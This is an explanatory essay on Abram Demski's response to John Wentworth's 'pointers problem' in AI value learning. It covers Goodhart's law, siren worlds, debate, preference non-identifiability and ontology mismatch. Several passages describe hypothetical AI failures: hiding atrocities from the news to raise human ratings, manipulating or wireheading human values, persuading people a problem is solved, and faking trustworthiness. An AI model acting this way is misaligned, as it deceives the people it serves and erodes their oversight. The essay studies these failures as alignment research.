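# Abram Demski's "The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations"

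## Wentworth's problem and the five problems Demski separates

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. It aims to get an AI system to infer what people value and act on it, instead of having its programmers write the values down in advance. In a November 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that it is hard even to say what an AI would be learning if it learned human values. Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded on 5 January 2021 with *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment.

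A woman in Leeds may care whether a man in Mumbai is happy, though she will never meet him or find out whether he is. Her concern rests on her world-model, the internal account of what exists and how it behaves that she uses to predict and to choose. The things and properties that the model treats as existing, here people and their happiness, make up its ontology. The man's happiness is a latent variable in the model, meaning a quantity that she can infer but cannot directly observe. Even if she met him, she would have to infer it from evidence such as his expression, which can mislead. She wants him to be happy, and merely believing that he is would not fulfil that wish.

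### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts from several observations about human values. People care about the state of the whole world, including parts they cannot see, so their values depend on things they will never know. More processing power would not help, because they also lack the data. More data of the same sort would not help either, because they care about what goes on inside things that look alike from outside. Looking at finer detail would not solve the problem, because people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, and they care about humans and trees, not molecules. They may also be wrong about which of these high-level things exist.

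To make the argument precise, he replaces the human with a textbook agent. It is Bayesian, so it holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Its world-model is a causal graph over variables $X$, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a utility function $u(X)$ scores how good each state of those variables is. The agent picks the action $x_a^*$ that maximises

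$$E[u(X) \mid do(X_a = x_a^*)]$$

The $do$ means the agent considers only what the action would cause and ignores what the action might be a sign of. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment, which sets aside the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it models. The agent works out only the parts of the graph it needs for a decision, so $u(X)$ can depend on people the agent has never thought about.

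The argument then goes in four steps.

1. Most of $X$ is latent. Eyes take in photons, and the agent infers trees, cars and other people from them. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.
2. Since the agent cares about trees and people and hardly at all about photon counts, $u$ is mostly a function of latent variables.
3. The agent cares about the true values of those variables, and its own estimates matter only as a guide. It maximises an expectation because it does not know $u(X)$, and nothing in the mathematics requires that it ever find out. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. The customers would mind if the names were missing, and they might never learn that they were.
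4. A latent variable has a true value only if it corresponds to something outside the model, and it may not. Wentworth's stock example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

The fourth step conflicts with the third. If an AI trying to help uses the human's world-model, it takes on the human's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses its own, better model, that model may contain nothing for $u$ to apply to. Building a better AI does not obviously help. Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that the human value function is a latent variable in the AI's model, so it is sensitive to errors in how designers specify that model. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the inputs to the value function are latent variables in the human's model, which designers cannot choose.

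The practical importance of this depends on how many human concepts fail to correspond to anything, which the argument leaves open. Wentworth thinks some do correspond. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could still notice that examining one tree tells you about others. He nevertheless called the problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, except for AI that purely imitates humans, whose problems he thought were mostly unrelated.

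His opening example shows what a failure might look like. An AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, its pictures probably won't draw attention to it, and the person ranks that world level with a peaceful one. A few pictures do show mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. It has learned to raise the person's estimate of $u$, and hiding a mass killing raises that estimate just as well as preventing one does.

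One possible fix is for the AI to describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. This works only if the person can foresee the results, which requires an accurate world-model into which the actions fit. A premodern thinker, for example, could not sensibly rank plans that involve genetic engineering. Wentworth also points out that his diagnosis of the news example, that the AI inflated an estimate of $u$, assumes that $u$ has a real value.

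### Where the word "pointers" came from

Wentworth ends up asking which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He also asks what "correspond" would have to mean before anyone could turn it into an objective for an AI. He calls this a problem about pointers because the agent's latent variables feel to it like real objects in the world, so they seem to point at something, and the problem is to find out what. He took the word from Demski, and wrote that he thought they meant the same thing by it but was not completely sure.

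The doubt was reasonable. Demski had been using the word since 2017 in a series of posts on "stable pointers to value", and the second, *Stable Pointers to Value II: Environmental Goals* (2018), describes the aim broadly as robustly pointing at what we want. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) settled on a narrower definition, an indirect reference to values that would not encourage the AI to hack whatever holds those values. They worry about tampering, whereas Wentworth asks what human concepts refer to, and an AI with no inclination to tamper would still face his question. In 2021 Demski described manipulation as the essence of what he had meant by pointers in *Embedded Agency*, and admitted that the earlier treatment had been vague.

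So one word already covered at least two concerns when readers came to Wentworth's post. Demski wrote his own post after several conversations about Wentworth's, having noticed that different people could take different issues as the main one. He thought all the issues were important, but he also thought Wentworth had articulated one of them in a way nobody else quite had, and he wanted to identify it.

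### The five problems

Demski's list has five entries, and he warns that they feed into each other so heavily that they can seem like one big problem.

1. Amplified values. People cannot evaluate options well enough for anyone to want an AI that simply optimises their evaluations. Somebody has to say what it would mean for them to judge with more knowledge, time or reasoning power than they have.
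2. Compressed pointers. Nobody can realistically write out human values in full and give them to a system. Designers need a small amount of information that directs the system to those values and gets it to learn them in an appropriate way.
3. Identifiability. Many different sets of values can fit the same human behaviour, and even unlimited data of that kind may not single out the right one. The woman in Leeds makes no choices that affect the man in Mumbai, so her choices cannot show how much she cares about him.
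4. Ontology mismatch. Suppose an AI had extracted human values exactly. It still would not automatically know how to optimise them, because they refer to things that its own world-model may not contain.
5. Wireheading and human manipulation. Wireheading is raising the measured reward or satisfaction by tampering with whatever does the measuring. An AI that is supposed to maximise human values, and is still unsure what they are, may have an incentive to change the values instead of serving them.

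Demski reads Wentworth as mainly describing ontology mismatch and partly describing amplified values. This fits how Wentworth defines the problem, as a question about correspondence between models. The amplified-values part is Wentworth's observation that people only ever work out small pieces of their world-model, while their values concern all of it.

Wentworth's examples cover more of these problems than his definition does, though, which probably explains some of the confusion. In the news example, the AI and the person could share the concept of a killing and things would still go wrong, because the person sees only a handful of pictures. That problem is mostly one of amplified values. His remarks about strangers our choices never affect are about identifiability. A reader who remembered the post's opening page would therefore name a different main problem than one who remembered the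 definition.

All five problems presuppose an attempt at value learning. Demski says that not every approach to alignment attempts this, and he does not claim that any should. He thinks approaches that do not rely on modelling humans are neglected and need more exploration. He discusses the five problems anyway because some form of value learning may turn out to be very important.

### Goodhart's law, and whether there is an exact target

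Demski lists Goodhart's law as item zero, before the five problems. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In alignment, the worry is that optimising hard for an approximate measure breaks its link with what it was meant to measure. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

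In regressional Goodhart, the measure is noisy. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will find that its tallest recruits are worse, on average, than their height suggested. Suppose true quality $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measured score $x$ is $y + 10$ or $y - 10$ with equal odds. An option that scores −7 almost certainly has a quality of 3, and one that scores 12 almost certainly has a quality of 2, so the lower-scoring option is almost certainly better. Someone who knows how the noise works can correct for it. In realistic cases the correction often takes too much computation, and it is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

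Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but changing the measure doesn't affect the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents deliberately game the measure. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four types to appear at roughly increasing levels of optimisation power, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Success against the earlier types is therefore weak evidence that the later ones can be handled.

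They also discuss quantilization, a way of optimising less hard. Suppose designers trust some distribution over actions, meaning that a random draw from it has an average error of at most $c$. A quantilizer discards all but the top-scoring fraction $f$ and picks at random from what is left. In the worst case, all of the error is in that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. Keeping the top 1% allows an expected error of up to 100 times $c$, and the guarantee disappears as optimisation gets stronger and $f$ shrinks towards zero. This bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be smaller. It also doesn't specify how designers would find a distribution they can trust.

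Demski treats all this as background because it explains why the five problems are hard but isn't one of them. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when an AI optimises a slightly wrong target, and Demski's version is that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The five problems are about how the target becomes wrong, or how the AI gets an incentive to corrupt it. Most of them would matter much less if a rough guess at human values were safe to optimise.

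A later commenter on the post objected to the phrase "approximate value function". If human values exist only within models of humans, whether people's own or an AI's, then such a function is "not really an approximation to anything specific". The commenter wanted an account that starts from fuzzy values and people's opinions about how others should extrapolate them, with precise values as the special case. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a sequence about Goodhart's law, similarly argues that a unique set of true values is no foundation for value learning, because someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could still draw different conclusions about what that person wants.

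As the commenter conceded, Demski makes basically the same points himself. He writes that people's limited processing power makes it unclear what it means for them to have specific values. He adds that although it is easy to say that people cannot evaluate their values precisely, it is hard to say what a more precise evaluation would be. He also argues that hidden variables may not objectively exist, so it is up to people to say what would make one model of those variables more accurate than another. He connects this with his wider work on how an AI could learn standards that nobody can fully state, and the post is now part of his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*.

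So the objection is mostly to the wording, and the danger remains. An exact target is the most favourable assumption for an AI that optimises a proxy, and Goodhart's law causes trouble even then, so dropping the assumption does not make the proxy any safer. But without an exact target, we can't score an AI in the obvious way, by how far its values are from the true ones, and someone has to say what would make one judgement about human values better than another.

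## Defining, pointing at and inferring human values

### Amplified values

Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* argues that an AI would go wrong if it searched for and brought about the future that a model of human judgement rated highest, even if the model predicted exactly how a person would rate any description of a possible future. The reason is siren worlds, which are futures that look wonderful to whoever inspects them but are terrible in ways the inspector never notices.

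A future is vast, and any inspection covers only a small part of it. Nobody has to design a siren world maliciously. If such futures are among the options, a search that ranks every option by how it looks will reach them. This is true even if good futures outnumber siren worlds, which need both the horror and the machinery to hide it, because the search selects only for looking good. A population of puppets whose every expression somebody controls will probably score higher on any visible measure of happiness than a population of happy people, because happy people don't spend all day demonstrating their happiness. A perfect model of human judgement has the same blind spots as the human, so it gives the siren world the same high rating.

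Searching less hard lowers the risk of choosing a siren world. If the only options were the combinations of 25 yes-or-no decisions, there would be $2^{25}$ futures, about 33.5 million, and probably none of them would be a siren world (unless one of the decisions was to switch on an AI that optimises for looking good). But a weaker search doesn't specify what better judgement would be, as amplified values are supposed to. Demski wants any proposal to include both an abstract statement of what it means to amplify human judgement and a concrete method of achieving it. He lists four candidates.

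| Proposal | What counts as the amplified judgement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The answer a person would give with help from other amplified people | Train a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the current model, then repeat |
| Debate | The winning side of an idealised debate between AIs, with human judges | Train AI debaters against each other |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together | None specified |
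| Recursive reward modelling | The utility function people would specify with help from powerful, aligned agents | Train agents that help people evaluate the next, more capable agents |

Demski works through both demands, a definition and a method, only for iterated amplification. Coherent extrapolated volition is the furthest from having a method, because no AI could simulate the ideal society and it would have to reason about what that society would conclude. Recursive reward modelling looks weaker on the definition, which assumes the helpers are already aligned. Debate has a clear definition and method, but it only works if bad options lose debates.

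### Can someone always explain what is wrong?

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute imagines a world that is terrible by human values and asks whether an honest, helpful AI could always explain why. He grants that a full description may be impossible, because people can absorb only so much, and even less if the explanation has to leave their values unchanged. But he thinks a summary should always exist. He argues that human values are vague and changeable, so a world can violate them only relative to some procedure that settles what they are. The AI could then name the violated value and the part of the procedure that produced it. If it couldn't do even that, Armstrong doubts that the world would violate human values at all.

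Demski hypothesizes from this that every bad proposal has an objection that someone could state and that would make a human discard it. If so, debate looks like a good form of amplification, because it systematically finds objections. I think this hypothesis is stronger than Armstrong's argument supports. Armstrong assumes a trustworthy AI does the explaining, and he thinks anyone who could build one has probably already solved alignment. The judge of a debate can't assume either side is honest, and a person may be unmoved to hear that a plan violates a value they would hold after long reflection.

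Demski raised his own doubt in the comments, after a reader suggested treating the hypothesis as a question in complexity theory. With ideal debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Demski replied that it seemed quite possible that people, given enough time for philosophical reflection, could point to morally important features of a plan that fall outside PSPACE. Debate would not be guaranteed to expose those features. This is a hunch, and he gives no example. The reader had a more practical worry, that a reasoning process certain to find the objection eventually might find it after the bad world has come about.

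### Comparisons, not totals

Wentworth's main comment on the post concerned what amplification has to improve. Demski had written that people lack the processing power to evaluate their values properly. Wentworth replied that people probably never evaluate their values at all. Suppose utility is a sum over features of the world, $u = \sum_i f(X_i)$, and a choice between options $a$ and $b$ affects only $X_3$. Then

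$$u(a) - u(b) = f(X_3^a) - f(X_3^b)$$

because every other term is the same on both sides and cancels. The agent compares two values of $f(X_3)$, or their expectations if it is unsure of $X_3$, and never computes the sum. The woman in Leeds can choose her sister a birthday present without working out how good the world is. The man in Mumbai drops out of the calculation, although she cares about him.

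In a later review of his post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth compares this to lazy evaluation in programming, where a short program can define an infinite list and the computer computes only the entries somebody asks for. On this view, amplification means extending people's comparisons to actions that change many things at once or whose effects take complicated information to assess. Improving a person's estimate of the total would be pointless, because the person doesn't have one.

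Wentworth thought Demski's points survived the correction, which also helps explain why siren worlds are so dangerous. Two entire futures differ in nearly every term, so almost nothing cancels, and people have never had to make that kind of comparison. But the terms cancel neatly only if utility is a sum. If the value of one person's income depends on what everyone else earns, the agent has to look at more than the variable it changes.

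### Compressed pointers

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of amplified values, designers would still need a compressed pointer to them. A newly hired carer can aim to do what a patient wants before knowing anything about her, and "find out what she wants and help her get it" is much shorter than a list of her wishes. An AI could likewise aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them, and its value function could be much simpler than a human's. Demski describes this as having aligned goals without having the same goals. In machine-learning terms, he is asking for a loss function (the score that a system is trained to reduce) that would get the system to learn human values.

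Much research on value learning assumes that an AI can identify human values by fitting a model of human behaviour with three parts: a utility function, a set of beliefs, and an account of human irrationality. The AI then keeps the utility function and combines it with better beliefs and better decision-making. If this worked, it would also solve amplification, since amplified values would be what people would choose with their errors removed. Demski doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so cleanly.

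One commenter, who defends shard theory, would rather skip the pointer. Shard theory holds that human values are learned influences on decisions, called shards, and that people don't have utility functions. The commenter asks instead how to train an AI whose thinking develops into caring about people. Demski prefers to start by teaching the system that its task is to pick up human values, because a system that has understood this can help correct later mistakes. He is also pessimistic about which values people would choose if they had to instil them directly.

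### Tea, coffee and the limits of simplicity

The three-part plan needs behaviour to reveal the three parts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour doesn't reveal them, even to an observer who already knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation. A reward function $R$ scores the actions available in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer has to find the right pair $(p, R)$ among those that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

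Take someone who always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Hypothesis | $R$(tea) | $R$(coffee) | Planner | What a helpful AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser who likes tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| Minimiser who likes coffee | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Fixed habit, no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

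Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor doesn't help choose between these explanations, even though some are bizarre, such as that a person reliably picks the drink they like less. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates something.

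1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra instructions. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. For any pair whatsoever, reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves behaviour unchanged. This also takes only a few instructions, so the true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

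All of this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct account of a real human is probably more complex than the trivial ones. It must specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine, and the policy alone doesn't determine those sizes. They present this claim about complexity as a conjecture. The sign flip doesn't depend on it and is the alarming part, because an AI that got the sign wrong would work against everything people care about.

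The tea drinker's answers and smiles are more behaviour, and they help only if the observer assumes that people tend to tell the truth or to smile at what they like. Looking inside her head has a similar limitation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which from her algorithm, but only if they already knew that the quantity inside it labelled "probability of winning" really was the probability of winning.

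### Savage's theorem

Demski adds an argument that doesn't depend on irrationality. Decision theory has theorems that recover a utility function from an agent's preferences, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved one that recovers the agent's probabilities too. Savage's theorem needs the agent's preferences over every possible mapping from states of the world to outcomes. With 10 states and 5 outcomes, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ mappings to rank. (Savage's axioms actually require infinitely many states, so this is a generous example.)

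Many of the mappings are nonsensical, such as one that gives you a pleasant picnic in exactly those states where there is a thunderstorm. No one will ever face a choice involving such a mapping, so no observer will see what anyone would choose. Demski concludes that what people prefer in their actual circumstances is weak evidence of what they would prefer in different ones. But the theorem only shows that a complete set of preferences would be enough. A smaller set might be enough if the observer could assume something about the shape of the utility function.

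### Adding human assumptions

Armstrong proposes adding assumptions of that kind. People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. By his result, they can't be doing this from behaviour and simplicity alone, so they must share some prior assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest finding a minimal set to build into an AI. But they cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that a person's judgement can change after hearing an argument.

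The shard theorist who commented on Demski's post thought the puzzle was artificial. They argued that a drive that makes someone buy ice cream is a drive for ice cream, and that no perfectly anti-rational drive exists that is against ice cream but always pushes the person to buy it. They added that people model others by reusing their model of themselves, so it would be unnatural to see yourself as valuing happiness and your neighbour as valuing misery and failing to achieve it. On this view, the answer is people's inductive biases, which make a learner generalise one way instead of another.

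Demski replied that their disagreement was mostly about language. A prior is just a way of learning, so a Bayesian would describe the same project as figuring out the human prior, and he was happy to say "inductive biases" instead. The commenter said they no longer disagreed on this point.

I think Demski is right about this. The objection gives a good reason to dismiss the minimiser who likes coffee, but that reason comes from a theory of how minds work, which is the sort of extra assumption Armstrong asks for. The objection gives less reason to dismiss the fixed habit, because plenty of people do drink tea out of habit. If shard theory counts that habit as a small value of its own, someone still has to decide whether an AI should serve it.

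### What later results change

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly worked out more exactly which assumptions support which conclusions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, it can identify the preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more about the rewards. Their proof uses an agent that, much like the tea drinker, takes the same action every time. Such an agent might be indifferent between all the options or care only about that one.

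The observer does much better if it assumes that the learner comes to choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, a noisy kind of rationality in which worse options still get chosen sometimes. Suppose someone settles into picking tea 90% of the time and coffee 10%. Then

$$R(\text{tea}) - R(\text{coffee}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx \frac{2.2}{\beta}$$

so the mistakes reveal how strong the preference is. But the model stipulates that $\beta$ is not negative. With a negative $\beta$, the same 90% would mean that the person prefers coffee, so the assumption has ruled out the minimiser before any data arrive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also accept that the model doesn't capture the bounded rationality of real people.

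Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices over time. For $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count $|S|(|A|-1)$ known values from behaviour and $1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$ unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discount on the future. With 10 situations and 2 actions, there are 10 known values and 211 unknowns.

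Observers can infer a single set of rewards from behaviour by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and that the discount and the reward for one action in each situation are known. If the assumption about that reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that rewards remain ambiguous even when beliefs and the discount are fixed, because a bonus for reaching a situation can offset a matching penalty for leaving it, with no effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that rewards which fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different choices once the environment changes.

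Training AI systems on human feedback has a similar limitation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the usual methods recover differences in reward only within the range of comparisons in the data. Wentworth's point about comparisons suggests that an AI needs only differences in reward, but it would need them for plans unlike any that people have compared.

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI agents. It assumes that the agent is optimal, that the observer can see the agent's utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where the observer has watched it. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a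 disease that also depends on blood pressure, and two world-models match every observation. If a second drug then fixes the patient's blood pressure, the AI would choose a different treatment under each model.

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. Still, I think the medical example supports Demski's point about unobserved circumstances better than Savage's theorem does, because it doesn't depend on how many questions an observer has time to ask. Even unlimited data from the original environment would leave both treatments possible. Real people are less predictable than this idealised agent, since their choices aren't optimal and their beliefs are often wrong.

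## When the AI does not share human concepts

### Why minds posit hidden variables

Even an AI that knew exactly what a person values could face ontology mismatch, because its world-model may lack the things that person values. Understanding why people have latent variables helps explain how they come to value such things.

Suppose a doctor records five symptoms as present or absent: low mood, insomnia, poor appetite, fatigue and trouble concentrating. There are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so a model that allows any pattern of correlations needs 31 probabilities (the last one follows, because they sum to 1). If the doctor supposes that a single hidden condition causes all five symptoms, the model needs 11 numbers, one for how common the condition is and two for each symptom (its probability with the condition and without it). With ten symptoms, the first model needs 1,023 numbers and the second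 needs 21.

The smaller model can't represent every pattern that the larger one can, so it sometimes fits worse. According to Demski's *The Pointers Problem*, people tend to prefer a model with a latent variable when it fits the data at least as well, is shorter to describe, and runs faster or needs a tolerable amount of computation. He suspects that the brain evolved under similar criteria.

None of these criteria requires the hidden condition to exist. But taking the smaller model literally means believing that the condition exists in addition to the symptoms. On that view, it is at least logically possible to have all five symptoms without the condition, or the condition without any symptoms. Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as if it were a hidden cause, but Demski says many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce each other. Insomnia causes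 fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, failing at work lowers mood, and low mood keeps the patient awake. On this account, depression consists entirely of the symptoms and the links between them.

If depression is a hidden cause that produces all five symptoms, a sleeping pill relieves one and leaves the other four. If the symptoms drive each other, better sleep may improve the rest as well. The difference also affects alignment, because people who adopted depression as a variable for convenience go on to care about it, and they want it gone whether or not it is a single thing.

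### The helper's view

Demski imagines people whose minds can't hold a detailed model of depression, and an AI whose model includes every symptom and link but has no variable for depression itself. In theory, the AI should be better at fighting depression than they are. But it could try to convince people that depression has been cured, since that is a tempting way to change a variable that exists only in their model. It could also rely on their flawed model, and perhaps search for a drug to treat a hidden cause that doesn't exist.

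Wentworth's answer is translation, which he describes in his 2020 post *Alignment as Translation*. The post considers what happens as computing power and data become almost free. Software could then predict the world from a model of molecules and fields, without needing concepts like cats or trees. Someone would have to translate what people want into the model's terms. Wentworth expects that AI will eventually do this, but "translate what people want" is itself a high-level human idea, so someone has to translate that instruction first. He compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and cars, without first explaining in Korean that they should be learning a language.

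One commenter doubted that an AI would model the world at such a low level, since people use many levels at once. Wentworth agreed that AIs with limited computing power would often use many levels too. But translating into an AI's high-level concepts is only easier if they resemble human ones, and he thought studying how both relate to the low level was the way to find out whether they do. Another commenter suggested bootstrapping, in which an AI that understands people 95% correctly could help build one that understands them better. Wentworth replied that a 95% accurate dictionary doesn't help you find the mistake in your first request for help. For example, you might ask an AI what *it* would say to convey something when you meant to ask what *you* should say, and the answers would be very similar until a case came up where the difference was disastrous.

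Demski thinks translation is close to the right approach, but not quite right. A good translation may not exist, and in that case he wants the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. For example, if someone values the happiness of ghosts, the nearest match in the AI's model might be that people *feel* the ghosts are happy, which would again give the AI a reason to persuade people that they are. A translator that could report an error would avoid this, but Demski would like graceful failure to follow from the AI's goal rather than be added separately. He also sees no strong reason why the person receiving help should want a translation at all.

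### The helped person's view

A person who can't understand the AI's model can't check a translation into it. She can still watch the AI and form beliefs about whether it is getting rid of depression. She can also look at its design, though not at everything it has learned, and form beliefs about whether it is trying to fool her.

Demski uses beliefs like these to define his criterion, tracking. The AI tracks depression if she believes that its estimates of depression correlate robustly with the truth, even if it doesn't use her model of depression. The estimates have to correlate with the true value rather than with her own estimate, because an AI that aimed to match her estimate could succeed by deceiving her.

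She can even believe that the AI tracks depression better than she does. Demski compares the AI to a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology, who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone is, even if they couldn't follow the theory. Someone can have a latent variable in their model without thinking that their model of it is the best one.

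Demski therefore suggests that AIs should try to maximise values according to models that humans believe track what people care about. This also addresses part of the problem of amplified values, because it lets the AI use models that are better by standards people endorse. Wentworth especially liked this formulation, commenting that he had reached a similar conclusion and that some level of any solution probably has to work this way.

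Some numbers show why the target has to be the truth and not agreement. Suppose a human judge classifies patients as depressed or not and is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

A copy of the judge would always agree with the judge, so rewarding agreement would favour the copy, which is right 80% of the time, over the AI that is right 95% of the time. Even an AI that never made a mistake would agree with the judge only 80% of the time. The 95% AI loses reward whenever it disagrees with the judge, even though it is right in about 83% of those cases ($0.19/0.23$).

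Agreement doesn't show which is more accurate, either. If the judge were right 95% of the time and the AI 80%, they would still agree 77% of the time. Anyone who thinks the AI is more accurate needs some other reason, such as the psychiatrist's record of effective treatments.

### Can beliefs about tracking be trusted?

The criterion's weak point is its need for outside reasons. People's beliefs about who tracks the truth are sometimes wrong. For centuries, patients believed that the physicians who bled them tracked disease very well. An AI could also lead people to believe that it tracks the truth by learning what persuades them and supplying it, such as fluent explanations, an impressive record, and many patients who report feeling better.

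Requiring the correlation to be robust and looking at the AI's design both help somewhat, but both rely on a person's judgement, which could be mistaken. Demski accepts this subjectivity because he thinks people have to decide what counts as a more accurate model of a hidden variable. That seems right as an account of what people want from an AI, but it doesn't provide a test that a deceptive AI would fail.

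Demski also points out that people could be confident that an AI's policy will accomplish good things without being confident that it tracks any particular variable. He calls a version of this "policy approval", in which the AI follows a policy that humans expect to turn out well. If an AI could learn how people think concepts ought to change, it might even drop "depression" and restate the underlying concern in other terms. Policy approval avoids the question of what depression is, but it relies more heavily on people to foresee roughly what a policy will do. Wentworth had already objected that people often can't foresee what an AI's actions will do.

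### What to do when there are no ghosts

Wentworth's ghost example confused some readers, because the natural reply is that an AI doesn't need to do anything for ghosts if there are none. Demski rebuilds the example in three stages.

1. You and almost everyone you know try to make the ghosts of your ancestors happy. This is central to your morality, and you use it to justify honesty, diligence and not murdering family members. Learning that there are no ghosts is now a serious problem for you.
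2. It still isn't a serious problem for an AI if your beliefs already include how you would respond to the news. The AI can infer your response and work from that.
3. Now suppose you wouldn't trust your response. Your beliefs would become incoherent, and although you would eventually settle on something, you have no confidence now that it would be good.

Demski describes three ways you might react. You might drop the explanations but keep the values, and still think lying is wrong. You might drop every value you had explained in terms of ghosts, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing, but not much concern for truth or family. Or you might go through your values one by one, keeping those you would have come to hold anyway and discarding those your belief in ghosts had distorted.

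Even if an AI correctly predicted which of these you would do, you could object to its treating the prediction as your considered view, because you would want to think about it first, ideally as a wiser person. Demski says you need philosophical help to work out how to update, and he calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem. The mismatch is then between the person's present and future concepts, as well as between the person's concepts and the AI's.

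A shard theorist who commented on *The Pointers Problem* wasn't worried, arguing that if only a few of your values take ghosts as an input, those values stop having any effect when you learn that ghosts don't exist, and the rest are unaffected. You still protect your family, because your concern for them never really depended on ghosts. The commenter granted that one could contrive a mind in which most values depended on a single variable that turns out not to correspond to anything real, but didn't find that possibility very troubling.

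This is a good answer for ghosts, and probably for most beliefs that people have given up. It is less reassuring for an AI whose concepts all differ from ours. Wentworth's argument applies to people and trees as much as to ghosts, and far more of what we value depends on the concept of a person than on the concept of a ghost.

Another commenter thought the example worked without raising the stakes. If someone lights incense for ghosts, an AI might conclude that there is no reason to light any, because there are no ghosts. But the person may also light it to fit in or because they like incense, and some of these other explanations look a little like values too. The AI has to choose between these explanations even in this trivial case.

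### Kosoy's loose model

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks part of the puzzle comes from treating the person's world-model as fixed. People learn, so she prefers to treat the model as a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that they update as they get evidence. The question is then how a utility function can apply to every hypothesis, including ones the person hasn't considered. Her review of Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives a formal answer.

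Kosoy starts with an ontological model. It has a set of states $S_{ont}$, a reward $r$ for each state, and deliberately loose rules for how states change, given as sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with its own states $S$, plus an interpretation map $\iota: S \to S_{ont}$ that assigns each detailed state to a loose one. The map has to respect how states change, so the detailed predictions must fall within what the loose model allows. The reward for a detailed state $s$ is then

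$$r(\iota(s))$$

The loose model of depression might contain only "depressed" and "not depressed", and put a depressed person's chance of recovering within a year only somewhere between 10% and 90%. One hypothesis could add a hidden cause, and another could add five linked symptoms, with a map that counts certain combinations as depression. The person's aim is well defined under both hypotheses, and she can pursue it before finding out which is true.

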